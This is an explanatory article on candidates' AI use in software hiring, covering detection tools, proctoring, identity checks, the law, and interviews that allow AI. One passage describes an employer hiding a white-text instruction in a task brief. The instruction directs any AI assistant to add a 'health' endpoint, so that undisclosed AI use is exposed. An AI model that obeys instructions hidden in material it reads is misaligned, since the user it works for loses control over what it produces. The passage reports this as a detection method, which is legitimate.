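The example assumed that AI gives everyone the same chance of passing. Many engineers would object that using AI well is now much of the job, so a score earned with AI may predict someone's work better than one earned without it. This could be true, but only if stronger candidates benefit more from AI than weaker ones.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright model how AI affects what employers can learn from a pitch, such as a cover letter. The quality of the pitch depends on the writer's effort and expertise, the boost from AI, and luck. If AI gave everybody the same boost, the order of the candidates would not change and employers would lose nothing. A boost that varies for reasons unrelated to expertise acts like extra luck and makes the pitch less informative. If experts get a much bigger boost than other people,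 the gap between them widens and employers can judge them more accurately.

They illustrate the model with a case in which expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. Without AI, the quality of the pitch accounts for half of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share is (1 + c)² / (4 + 2c), where c is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more. If the two are unrelated, c is 0 and the share drops to a quarter. It returns to a half when c is about 0.62, which here is a correlation of about 0.44. So experts have to gain a good deal more than others before AI makes the pitch a better signal than it was.

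Cowgill and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2023, in which 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a business idea. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Evaluators with experience in the field then estimated how likely the writer was to have experience in it too. When writers used ChatGPT, the evaluators made 4% to 9% more errors and became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. But among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and the evaluators' judgments improved. One possible reason is that experts knew enough English terms in their field to guide ChatGPT well.

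The effect may be small partly because the pitches were weak signals of experience to begin with. Evaluators judged 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts' pitches more than 60% likely to come from someone with experience. The researchers also told evaluators which writers could use ChatGPT, information that an employer facing secret AI use doesn't have.

For a coding test to meet the condition, candidates using the same model would have to get clearly different scores because of a skill the job needs. Short tests are unlikely to do this. When Hickman and colleagues tried six ways of prompting GPT-4 on the verbal test, the results ranged from the 91st to the 99th percentile. Switching from GPT-3.5, which was free, to GPT-4, which cost $20 a month, raised the average result from the 45th percentile to the 95th. A candidate's score would have reflected their subscription much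 more than their skill with AI. A long task with no maximum score has a better chance. The candidate with the best two-hour result on Anthropic's second test relied heavily on Claude 4.

*Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) found that candidates who said they had used AI did not systematically differ from others in their potential fit for the job. This suggests that it isn't only weak candidates who use AI. But fit scores don't measure job performance, and equal AI use by both groups would do little to improve the test in the example. If 30% of the able candidates also used AI, and it raised those users' pass rate from 80% to 95%, the able share of passes would be 36% instead of 34%.

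People's work still differs when they use AI, but the differences can be harder to see. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to do the job well after ChatGPT's release, but clients could no longer tell from the letter who had spent longer. An employer who knows that everyone used the same model can make the task harder and compare the results. But if some people secretly use AI despite a ban, the employer can't tell whether a high score came from a strong programmer working alone or a weak one with a good model.

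## Can employers prevent or detect cheating?

Employers can make cheating harder, and interviewing candidates in person is the measure most likely to stop it. Software that looks for signs of AI use misses many cheats and flags some honest candidates, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating. Some kinds of monitoring are also illegal in the European Union.

### Rules and honesty statements

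The easiest measure is to tell candidates whether they may use AI and ask them to confirm that they followed the rule. ISE found that 82% of the graduate employers it surveyed in 2026 gave candidates guidance on AI, up from 55% the year before. Reports of misconduct rose over the same period, so the guidance has not obviously reduced cheating, though employers may be giving more guidance because they are seeing more cheating.

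Gergely (2025), in *Tech hiring*, describes how the startup maestro.dev tested its candidates' honesty about using AI. Herval Freire, its head of engineering, asked about 20 promising candidates to build a small web service at home with two endpoints, which are addresses where other programs can request data. He preferred that they not use AI but allowed it if they said where they had used it. Only four finished. Three said they had used no AI, and the fourth claimed to have used it only to clean up the documentation.

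Freire had hidden an instruction in the brief, in white text, telling any AI assistant to add another endpoint called "health" that returned "uh-oh". All four submissions included that endpoint. Four people is a tiny sample, and the 16 who dropped out may have been more honest. Still, these candidates hid their AI use even though the rules let them admit it.

The hidden-text trap costs nothing, but it may not work for long. A candidate who selects the text will see the instruction, and a newer model may flag it. Screen readers can also read hidden text aloud, which could confuse a blind candidate.

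Clear rules still help honest candidates, who would otherwise have to guess what the employer will accept. The rules also make it fairer to reject someone who breaks them. The objection is that an unenforced rule mainly disadvantages the people who obey it.

### Custom and follow-up questions

Custom questions stop candidates from looking up published answers, but they protect much less against current models than they did in interviewing.io's experiment. Good questions also take a long time to write and lose much of their value once a candidate posts them online.

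Follow-up questions are a cheaper way to detect cheating. After a candidate solves "Two Sum", the interviewer might ask how the solution would change if the list were already sorted. The program would no longer need a hash table. It could start with the smallest and largest numbers and move inwards, dropping the largest if the sum is too high and the smallest if it is too low. A candidate who understood the original solution can usually work this out, but one reading from a hidden assistant has to wait for a new answer.

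Freire also asked suspected cheats about their hobbies. Some who had talked fluently about a difficult data structure froze and searched other parts of the screen. This suggests cheating, but an unexpected personal question can also fluster a nervous person. AI assistants that listen to the interviewer can also answer such questions.

The security training company PentesterLab (2026), which sells interview exercises, recommends watching candidates work on a practical problem with their screens shared. Its founder, Louis Nyffenegger, argues that AI can supply the right answer but cannot fake the way a person makes a mistake and recovers from it. This claim is too strong, because a candidate could ask a model for a plausible mistake. But acting out a believable mistake while reading hidden instructions is much harder than reading out a finished solution.

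Follow-up questions can make interviews less consistent if each interviewer improvises. PentesterLab largely solves this problem by supplying suggested questions with expected answers.

### Proctoring and restricted browsers

Proctoring software usually records the candidate's screen, webcam and microphone during a test. A restricted browser blocks other tabs, copying and pasting, and sometimes other programs. A person may watch live or review the recording later.

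Proctoring tools make the simplest kinds of cheating harder, such as pasting a question into a chatbot in another tab, but they have trouble detecting a second device. One remote software company hired a senior data engineer who barely had entry-level skills and dismissed them after about two weeks. According to Gergely, the engineer admitted to passing the interviews with three tools, sometimes used at the same time, including Interview Coder and ChatGPT in voice mode on a phone near the camera but out of view. Makers of proctoring software can look for known assistants, but the makers of those assistants can change their products in response.

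Proctoring can be worthwhile even if it stops only some of the cheating. In the earlier example, halving the number of cheats would raise the share of passing candidates who are able from 34% to 41%. But if one able candidate in ten refused to take the monitored test, that share would rise only to 38%, and the employer would have 144 able people to choose from instead of 160.

Some candidates have good reasons to refuse proctoring. They may not want a possible employer to record their home or install software on their computer. Others share a room or have a poor internet connection. It is hard to judge whether proctoring is worth these drawbacks because there seems to be little independent evidence on how often the software catches hidden assistants or flags honest applicants.

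### Typing, gaze and timing

Software can also record how code is entered. People who write their own code add a few characters at a time, while someone who pastes in a model's answer adds hundreds at once. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) examined typing records from 487 programming students in 2019, before they had access to language models. Only 0.2% of the 1,331 records contained an insertion of more than 100 characters.

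They then tested whether software could recognize people who had handed a whole programming task to AI. They had no recordings of anyone doing this, so they simulated 150 cases in which one or two large blocks of code appeared early, followed by small edits. They mixed these with 219 records of real people, some of whom had used AI for help. The software identified the simulated cases almost perfectly and wrongly flagged only one real record. With one error in 219, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 2.5%.

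The software was much worse at telling unaided work from ordinary AI help. Davalos and Zhang see this as a good thing because many teachers allow such help, but an employer that bans AI would want to catch it. The method also fails completely if a candidate retypes the model's answer at a steady pace, and people who use hidden assistants in live interviews already have to do something like this.

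Honest candidates can also produce suspicious records, for example by writing code in another editor and pasting it in, dictating it, or reconnecting after working offline. Davalos and Zhang therefore say assessors can use a flag to start a conversation but must never treat it as an accusation. They recommend telling people beforehand what the software records and showing them the same timeline the assessor sees. They also want the software's developers to check false-alarm rates for different groups, since people working in a second language pause differently.

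In live interviews, employers mostly rely on interviewers to notice something odd. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that candidates using AI tend to pause, say something like "That's a good question", and then answer in unusually formal language. His agency usually ends the interview when it detects this. The staffing firm 4 Corner Resources says hiring managers have also noticed that AI-assisted answers lack normal hesitations and false starts. But a well-prepared candidate may give a polished answer, and someone who isn't speaking their first language may pause and sound formal.

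After dismissing the data engineer, the remote company told its interviewers to watch for AI. Over the next two weeks they flagged five of 50 applicants, or 10%, as almost certainly using it. Without independent evidence about those five people, we can't tell how much of that 10% was cheating and how much was mistaken suspicion. A webcam program that tracks a candidate's eyes has the same problem, because people look away from the screen for many reasons.

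### Detectors of AI-written code

Traditional plagiarism checkers compare a program with other submissions and known sources. They can't reliably catch AI-written code because a model usually writes something new, as *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) explains. They may still help if many candidates use the same model. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that programs from one model can look suspiciously similar to each other.

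Newer detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI code. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses two versions of a small language model, one trained further on AI-written code and the other on human code. For each piece of a program, it compares the probabilities the two versions give. If the AI version gives a variable name a probability of 20% and the human version gives it 5%, the name is evidence that AI wrote the code. The detector averages this evidence, on a logarithmic scale, over the whole file.

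A new detector was tested on 11,773 files that AI models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had written or changed, and on 2,541 files written by people. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the human files, it caught 48% of the AI files. The best earlier detector caught 36%.

The detector scored 83 to 91 on files that AI had written completely, but only 50 to 63 when AI had finished, filled in or revised a person's code. Calling every file human would score between 33 and 40 on the same scale. When the researchers left comments out of the analysis, a simpler version of the detector caught 21% of AI files instead of 47%, so a candidate could probably avoid detection more often just by deleting comments.

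Xu and colleagues also tested the detector for false alarms on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, and it flagged fewer than 1%. But the rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the average, so candidates who choose a less common language may be wrongly flagged more often. A version of the tool that highlighted individual lines was much less reliable. It wrongly flagged 17% of the lines in the human files, and an interviewer could easily mistake the highlights for proof of cheating.

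Detectors often look far better in published results because researchers test them on the same kind of code they trained them on. Under these conditions, one detector, described in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), misclassified only 0.42% of 47,695 human-written samples. On a collection of code from other researchers, a version of Xu and colleagues' detector caught 14.5% of AI code, with 1% false alarms. After they trained it on examples from that collection, it caught 94%. An employer can't train a detector on whichever model and style of prompt its next candidate will use. *AICD Bench* (2026) likewise criticizes earlier tests for rarely changing the model, the programming language and the kind of task at the same time.

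*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three existing detectors on 18 human-written programs and 126 AI-written ones. Two labelled almost everything AI-written, and the third, the commercial detector GPTZero, did little better than chance. Asking OpenAI's GPT-5-mini whether a person or a model had written the code worked better, with 76% to 96% accuracy. But with 18 human programs, misclassifying one changes the false-alarm rate by more than five percentage points. Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as models change. This is plausible, but most of the AI code in the test came from older models, so the results mainly show that detectors fail on unfamiliar code.

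Student assignments are closer to hiring tests. Earlier studies cited in *Argus* (2026) found that detectors were right only about half the time on student code, and that those that caught more AI code also accused more honest students. Small changes to the AI code made it much harder to detect. *Droid* (2025) found that some detectors that were good at spotting disguised AI code also labelled a lot of human code as AI-written.

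Cheating is probably even harder to detect on short puzzles than on assignments. There are only a few sensible ways to write the hash-table solution to "Two Sum", so an honest candidate's answer may be almost identical to a model's.

Even a correct flag is hard to prove. In an ordinary plagiarism case, an assessor can compare the copy with the original, but AI-written code has no public original, as *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) points out.

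### How many honest people does a detector accuse?

Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test and 100 of them cheat. A detector that flags 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest candidates will flag 90 cheats and 45 honest people, so a third of the people it flags are honest.

If only 2% cheat, the same detector flags 18 cheats and 49 honest people, so about 73% of those flagged are honest. The proportion is higher because there are far fewer cheats to find and slightly more honest people to flag by mistake. With these error rates, most of the people flagged are honest whenever fewer than about 5.3% of candidates cheat.

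| Detector | Candidates who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 20 of 1,000 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Catches 48%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 of 1,000 | 48 | 9 | 16% |
| Catches 48%, wrongly flags 1% | 20 of 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The last two rows use the results for Xu and colleagues' detector. It flags far fewer honest candidates, but it misses more than half of the cheaters. An employer that uses it to reject candidates will still advance many cheaters to the next round.

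Employers seldom know how many of their candidates cheat. If between 5% and 30% cheat in live interviews, the share of honest people among those the 90% detector flags could range from 51% at the lowest cheating rate to 11% at the highest.

A company with thousands of applicants might accept these errors, because rejecting 5% of honest people hardly affects whom it can hire. The errors harm a wrongly rejected candidate much more, especially if several employers use the same software and it keeps misjudging them. Judging by the admissions that Cawley reported, most recruiters have made a similar mistake.

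### Asking candidates to explain or change their code

It is better to use a flag to decide whom to question. In the first row of the table, the employer could talk to all 135 flagged candidates about their code. If these conversations also caught 90% of the cheats and wrongly failed 5% of the honest candidates, 81 cheats and about two honest candidates would remain accused.

That calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But an honest candidate who is nervous or isn't using their first language may both pause a lot and struggle to explain their code. If a quarter of the 45 honest people failed the conversation, about 11 of them would still be accused.

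The conversation is useful even when nobody has flagged the candidate. An interviewer can ask why the program uses a particular data structure, introduce a bug, or ask for a small new feature. Someone who submitted the browser calculator from earlier might have to add a percentage key while the interviewer watches. Freire once asked a candidate to change the colour of a button in a program with only two files, and the candidate couldn't find the button.

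Instructors surveyed for *Editrail* (2026) reported similar problems with students who couldn't explain AI-generated code during office hours or interviews. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) found that homework done by GPT-4 was almost indistinguishable from a good student's, so a student could probably use it to pass a remote course. But if students had to present their solutions in person, even small mistakes by the AI could cause them serious problems.

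A candidate who studies the model's code carefully may pass this check, but the employer still learns that the person can understand code they didn't write, which engineers increasingly do at work. Over a video call, a hidden assistant can explain the code for the candidate. Making changes live is harder to fake, but the check is strongest in person.

The main drawback is the time it takes engineers. A 20-minute conversation with each of the 464 people who passed in the earlier example would take about 155 hours, so most employers would have to narrow the list first. Honest people can also fail. Someone who wrote the code two weeks ago may have forgotten the details, and Behroozi's experiment showed how much worse people can do with an interviewer watching. Letting candidates reread their code before the interview helps, as does judging the change they make more than how smoothly they talk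 about it.

### Identity checks

Asking candidates to explain their code won't stop a skilled impostor. An identity check should show that the person named in the application is the one who interviews and later starts work. Employers can compare the candidate's face with an official document, ask for live video instead of a recording, and keep a photograph to check against the new hire on the first day.

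Checking records alone is not enough, because an applicant can use the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record. This is how the North Korean worker described earlier got a job at KnowBe4. heise's *Cheating with AI* describes the wider scheme, in which North Korea placed IT workers in Western companies under false names to earn money and steal company secrets or cryptocurrency. The company that dismissed its data engineer couldn't be sure that the person lived in the United States, as they had claimed.

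SHRM's *Quick Hits August 25* cites a Gartner projection that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028. Not every fake profile leads to an impostor in an interview, but employers clearly take the risk seriously. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026) calls the new checks on candidates a depressing result of the AI arms race in recruitment.

Checking identity documents early in hiring also creates risks for honest candidates. A passport shows a person's age and nationality, which can lead to discrimination, and the employer has to store the copy safely. An employer can limit these problems by checking only finalists' documents.

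Some employers use personal recommendations to decide whom to trust. At the company with the data engineer, four of five recent hires had been recommended by someone who knew them, and a senior director said the company might skip the in-person interview for such candidates. This saves money but puts people without friends in the industry at a disadvantage. A friend can also vouch that a candidate is a real person without knowing whether they write good code.

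### The return to in-person interviews

In a face-to-face interview, the interviewer can check an identity document, provide the computer and see whether the candidate is using a phone. A hidden earpiece might still work, but it is much harder to use with an interviewer at the same table.

The consulting firm McKinsey was early to return to in-person interviews. Shibu (2025), in *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, reports that around the start of 2024 McKinsey began asking hiring managers to meet candidates at least once before making an offer. Google's Sundar Pichai said in June 2025 that the company would introduce at least one in-person round "to make sure the fundamentals are there". Cisco also brought back in-person interviews for part of its hiring.

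The best-known estimate of the move to in-person interviews comes from Coda Search/Staffing, a recruitment firm in Dallas. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* reports that about 5% of the firm's clients asked for them in 2024 and 30% in 2025, while heise puts the 2025 figure at one in three. Both took the estimate from the same Wall Street Journal article, so it is one recruiter's view of its own clients. In a Gartner survey cited by Okoone's *AI-enabled cheating in virtual interviews drives a return to in-person hiring*, 72.4% of recruiting leaders leaned towards in-person interviews as a way to fight fraud, but this doesn't show how many held them.

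Since August 2025, employers seem to have added supervision mostly at the end of the process. Olejniczak (2026), in *Why HR Is Returning to the In-Person Interview*, expects early screening to stay virtual while the final interview moves back to the office. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, December 2026) reports that Greenhouse, a maker of hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. More than half of the employers had added an interview with a human, which slowed hiring. Some of those interviews were probably on video, so the figure doesn't show how many employers now meet candidates in person. OpenAI still holds its final interviews online by default.

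Holding the in-person round last saves money. The remote company in Gergely's account expected travel and accommodation to cost $1,500 to $2,000 per candidate. At Perry's average of 17.6 interviewees per technical hire, flying everyone in would cost roughly $26,000 to $35,000, compared with $4,500 to $6,000 for three finalists. But candidates can still cheat in the earlier remote rounds and keep some honest candidates from reaching the final.

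Travel also changes who gets the job. Employers have a reason to prefer local candidates, and people who care for children or can't take a day off may have to withdraw. Someone who needs a visa may not be able to come. A disabled candidate may find the journey exhausting or the building inaccessible, while a video interview lets them use their own equipment at home. People who get anxious in interviews may do worse in an unfamiliar office, in which case the employer stops some cheating but measures skill less accurately.

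Shibu cites a 2023 survey by the American Staffing Association in which 70% of more than 2,000 US adults preferred an in-person interview to a phone or video call. The survey covered the general public, so it is weak evidence about programmers applying to distant companies or about disabled candidates. An employer can reduce the harm of requiring in-person interviews by paying for travel in advance, offering a local test centre, and allowing a supervised remote interview when someone has a good reason.

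An in-person round makes an old test as useful as it was before AI, but no more useful. If a LeetCode-style question predicted job performance poorly in 2019, it will still predict it poorly when asked in person.

### What the law allows

The clearest legal limit on monitoring candidates is the EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and also protects job candidates, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission approved these guidelines two days later, but they are not binding (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

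The ban covers conclusions drawn from biometric data, such as facial expressions, posture, voice or the way a person types. The guidelines still allow a school to track students' eyes in an online exam to see whether they are using forbidden material, but not to detect anxiety. The same reasoning probably applies to employers, who could use software to record that a candidate kept looking to the left, but not to infer from their face that they were nervous and therefore cheating.

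Software marketed as recognizing dishonest intentions is legally riskier in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work seems to cover emotions but not intentions, while the European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering both. Employers can't rely on the ban's safety exception, because the Commission says it doesn't extend to fraud prevention.

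Recruitment software also falls under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus*. A cheating detector that helps decide who gets a job would probably count as high-risk. The rules require risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone them (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and the change is now law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and adds that systems already on the market by then must comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

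The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software when they seriously affect a person, including in recruitment. An employer that automatically rejects everyone a detector flags therefore already takes a legal risk.

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so the rules depend on the state. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of a person's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The law probably doesn't cover an ordinary video recording, but it might cover software that maps a candidate's face to confirm their identity or follow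 their gaze.

Illinois also has a law, in force since 2020, that applies to employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews. They must first tell candidates, explain how the AI works and get their consent, and must delete a recording within 30 days if the candidate asks. Since 2020, Maryland has required a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. Littler's *Annual Employer Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes a growing conflict as states pass more AI laws and the White House tries to limit them. Of the employers it surveyed, 84% expected new AI rules to affect them in the coming year.

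Disability law applies to all of these measures. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, US employers with at least 15 employees must make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, unless doing so would cause the employer undue hardship. A restricted browser may block the screen reader a blind candidate needs, and gaze-tracking software may flag someone whose eye condition causes involuntary movements. Such a candidate could ask for a human invigilator or a different test format. A ban on AI may also need exceptions, because some candidates rely on AI-based dictation or captions to take part in the interview.

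## What do interviews that allow AI measure?

Some employers now let candidates use AI openly in interviews, while an interviewer watches how they break the problem down, check the model's code and explain the result. This is closer to the way many engineers now work than an interview without AI. But there seems to be no public evidence that the scores predict job performance, and a badly designed interview can measure the model's ability more than the candidate's.

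### How Canva, Meta and Google run the interview

The design software company Canva was early to replace its interview on algorithms and data structures, in which backend and frontend candidates wrote all the code themselves. Canva had found that AI tools could solve the interview questions correctly in seconds, according to Newton, in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. In June 2025 it announced a new interview in which it expects candidates to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude.

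Newton contrasts a question that asks for Conway's Game of Life with one that asks for a system to control takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. The Game of Life is a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. A few sentences give all the rules, so a model can write the program straight away. The airport question gives almost no further detail.

A model that gets only the airport request might put every aircraft in one queue in order of arrival. The program would run, but a plane short of fuel would wait behind those that arrived earlier. A good candidate would first ask the interviewer how many runways there are, which aircraft get priority and what happens when a runway closes, then include the answers in the instructions for the model.

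*AI Interview Success* (Hörnlund, 2025) describes the strongest sessions from the interviewer's side. Candidates bring their own editor with a basic project already set up, and start by settling the requirements and sketching a design. They then have the model write skeleton code and routine parts, and stop to think when it suggests something complicated or unfamiliar. At the end they explain their decisions and point out what would need more work before real users could rely on the code. If the interviewer asks a question along the way, candidates should say what they think before getting help from AI.

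Canva assesses problem-solving, understanding of the code, and how well the candidate works with AI. Hörnlund has seen candidates fail because they left too much to the model, rushed to add features without checking them, or lost sight of the task while demonstrating clever prompts.

Meta's plan to let candidates use an AI assistant in coding interviews became public when 404 Media obtained internal messages asking employees to volunteer for mock interviews. The company began introducing the new round in October 2025, according to the interview-preparation company Exponent, and it replaced one of two traditional coding rounds.

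In May, Shibu (2026) reported on Google's version in *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, citing an internal document that Business Insider had seen. Candidates look for bugs in an existing codebase and try to make it faster, with help from Google's Gemini model. Interviewers assess "AI fluency", which includes writing prompts, checking the model's output and debugging.

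For example, the code might search a list of 10,000 customers from the beginning for each of 10,000 orders. Gemini could suggest storing each customer's details after the first search. That would make the program much faster, but if a customer moved, later orders would go to the old address. The candidate has to notice the problem, and the interviewer can ask how they would test for it.

By contrast, Prepfully's *Google Software Engineer Coding Interview* describes ordinary Google coding interviews as 45-minute sessions in a shared editor that can't run code. The candidate gets a basic question and then a harder follow-up, and the interviewer scores algorithms, coding, communication and problem solving from 1 to 4 each. It isn't clear how AI fluency fits into those scores.

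Google planned to start the pilot in the second half of 2026 with some US teams hiring for junior and mid-level jobs, and to expand it if it went well. Fraga (2026), in *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida em vagas*, reported on 20 October that Google now required AI fluency for engineering jobs and was testing Gemini in coding interviews. Voss (2026), in *A proposal*, described it as still a pilot on 2 November. Google doesn't appear to have published any results.

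The pilot is part of a wider change. Google is replacing another traditional interview for early-career candidates with a session on open-ended engineering problems, and its behavioural round will include a technical discussion of the candidate's past work. The main reason for such changes is how much code AI now writes. Northeastern University reports that Sundar Pichai wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

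Smaller companies have gone further. Shopify and the payroll company Rippling let candidates bring their own AI assistants to live coding interviews. SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, lets candidates use AI to write a function if they can explain the logic and debug it when asked. A hiring manager at the startup Tolan deliberately gives candidates too little time to finish a polished product, to see what they choose to sacrifice. One successful candidate built a small game to entertain users while they waited for a language model to reply.

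### Employers that keep AI out of most rounds

The trading firm Jane Street still runs most of its coding interviews without AI, although most of its engineers use language models every day. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, from November 2026, explains that the firm wants people with good instincts for building software and doesn't think it needs a language model to find them. The firm also doesn't want to penalise candidates who have little experience with AI.

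Since the summer, Jane Street has been trying new interview rounds with university candidates who come to its offices. These rounds involve less coding and more software design, checking code quality, and using language models. The firm has not described them in detail because it expects them to change.

Emily Cohen, head of people and operations at Cognition, compared an interview without AI to a maths test without a calculator. The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle whether interviews should allow AI, because teachers do set tests without calculators to check whether pupils understand arithmetic. An engineer who can't tell when a model's code is wrong may produce a lot of bad code quickly. Interviewers can check for this weakness with an unaided test, though asking the candidate to find faults in the model's code is more direct.

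There is also a statistical reason to change only some of the rounds. In the earlier example, each coding interview had a validity coefficient of 0.30 and scores from different interviews correlated at 0.5, so the average of four interviews had a validity of about 0.38. Suppose the employer replaces one of the four with an AI-allowed interview. Its scores might still correlate at 0.5 with the others if it mostly tests the same skills, but at only 0.2 if it tests different ones.

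| Validity of the AI-allowed interview | Validity of the average if it tests the same skills | Validity of the average if it tests different skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

An interview that tests different skills can therefore improve the process even if it predicts performance less well than the one it replaces. In this example, the employer gains as long as the new interview's validity is above about 0.19. A new interview that tests the same skills has to predict performance better than the old one to be worth the change. The numbers are invented, but the example supports the cautious approach of Meta and Jane Street, which kept traditional coding rounds alongside the new ones.

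Rieseberg's team at Anthropic went further and dropped coding interviews altogether. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that Rieseberg has led engineering on Claude.ai and the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The decision covers only Rieseberg's team, though Voss notes that people often misreport it as company policy. Another Anthropic team was still using its programming puzzles to hire performance engineers in January 2026.

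Rieseberg argues that the most effective people on the team succeed regardless of how well they do on coding tests. This is weak evidence because those people had probably passed a coding interview to join, a problem that also weakens Google's comparison of interview scores with later performance. Rieseberg's stronger argument is that Claude is now better than people at the work that coding tests cover, so the skill matters less in the job.

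### What hiring professionals think

In *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 people in 10 countries who help hire software engineers. Half of them let candidates use AI in technical interviews. Only a third worked for an organisation with an official policy on AI in candidate assessment, but 58% had changed their own criteria.

Interviewers who allowed AI mostly said that candidates would use it at work anyway. One thought "it would be weird" to forbid a tool that the job requires. Others wanted to see how candidates prompt a model and whether they review its output. One used open-ended problems on which AI gave no clear advantage, so there was little reason to ban it.

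Those who banned AI mostly wanted to see what candidates could do alone. One argued that people without basic skills can't build good software just by using AI. But not all of them opposed allowing AI in interviews in principle. One said the interview questions hadn't caught up yet, and another expected the ban to change.

Only 27% were very or extremely confident that their interviews could tell genuine skill from AI-assisted work, while 36% were moderately confident and 36% were slightly or not at all confident. These percentages probably represent six, eight and eight people, with two others unsure. Three-quarters of respondents said AI had made it harder to judge candidates. One described people who prepared very well with AI, got the job and then turned out to be less skilled than expected.

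Mahmoud and colleagues report confidence for all respondents together, so the survey can't show whether interviewers who allow AI feel more or less sure of their judgment than those who ban it. That comparison would have been more useful. The survey also had only 24 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, a half-and-half split would be consistent with a true share of about 31% to 69%, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media.

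A 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells software for coding interviews, suggests that fewer employers ban AI. In it, 34% of hiring leaders said that they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, reports the figure and warns against treating it as a precise measure of the whole industry. The other 66% do not necessarily allow AI, because some employers may have no rule or decide case by case.

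Mahmoud and colleagues' respondents disagreed about how much skill with AI should count. Half either strongly preferred candidates who could demonstrate it or always gave it priority, while a third had no preference. Two employers could therefore watch the same AI-allowed interview and reach opposite decisions, so each needs to decide beforehand which parts of the performance to score.

### Does the score measure the person or the model?

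If a model writes correct code for every candidate, their ranking can change. Google marks candidates on algorithms, coding, communication and problem solving. Suppose that without AI one candidate would get 3, 4, 2 and 3, a total of 12, and another would get 3, 2, 3 and 3, a total of 11. If AI brings both up to 4 for coding, the totals become 12 and 13, and the second candidate ranks higher.

This could be an improvement if engineers on the team rarely write code by hand, because the second candidate's better communication may then matter more than the first one's coding. But if the second candidate's coding is too weak for them to spot the model's mistakes, the employer has picked the wrong person. The problem-solving mark should reflect this weakness, but only if the interviewer makes the candidate check something that is wrong.

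An employer can find out how much the model contributes by testing it on the question without a candidate. Suppose the model alone scores 10 out of 16 over several attempts. If candidates using the same model score between 7 and 15, they are changing the result, sometimes for the worse. If nearly everyone scores 10, the interview is measuring the model. The employer has to repeat this check whenever a stronger model comes out, as Anthropic found with its take-home task.

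Tristan Hume, who designed that task, worried that the best strategy for candidates would become sitting back and watching Claude work. This is a serious problem for any long task with full instructions and an automatic score, because candidates who interfere only slow the model down, and someone who understands nothing can do as well as an expert.

In Canva's format, candidates gain less by letting the model do the work, because it lacks some of the information and they have to defend the result. Neither protection is complete. A candidate can ask the model what to ask the interviewer, and a current model would probably think of runway closures and planes short of fuel, which would make the airport question much less useful. The interviewer can still see where the questions came from if the candidate shares their screen, and can ask why an answer changed the design.

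An employer that allows AI must also decide when candidates should put it aside. Hörnlund asks candidates to give their own opinion first, but on a video call a hidden assistant could supply it. Candidates who are allowed to use AI to write code still have a reason to hide a model that helps them explain it. An interview that allows AI is therefore more trustworthy in person, like the supervised round that Pichai promised in 2025.

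Having an interviewer present also raises the problem seen in Behroozi's experiment, in which students did much worse when watched. Candidates in an AI-allowed interview have to read the model's code, judge it and talk to the interviewer while being watched. An interviewer who expects constant commentary may mark down someone who needs a few quiet minutes to read 200 lines of code properly.

### Do paid tools and practice favour some candidates?

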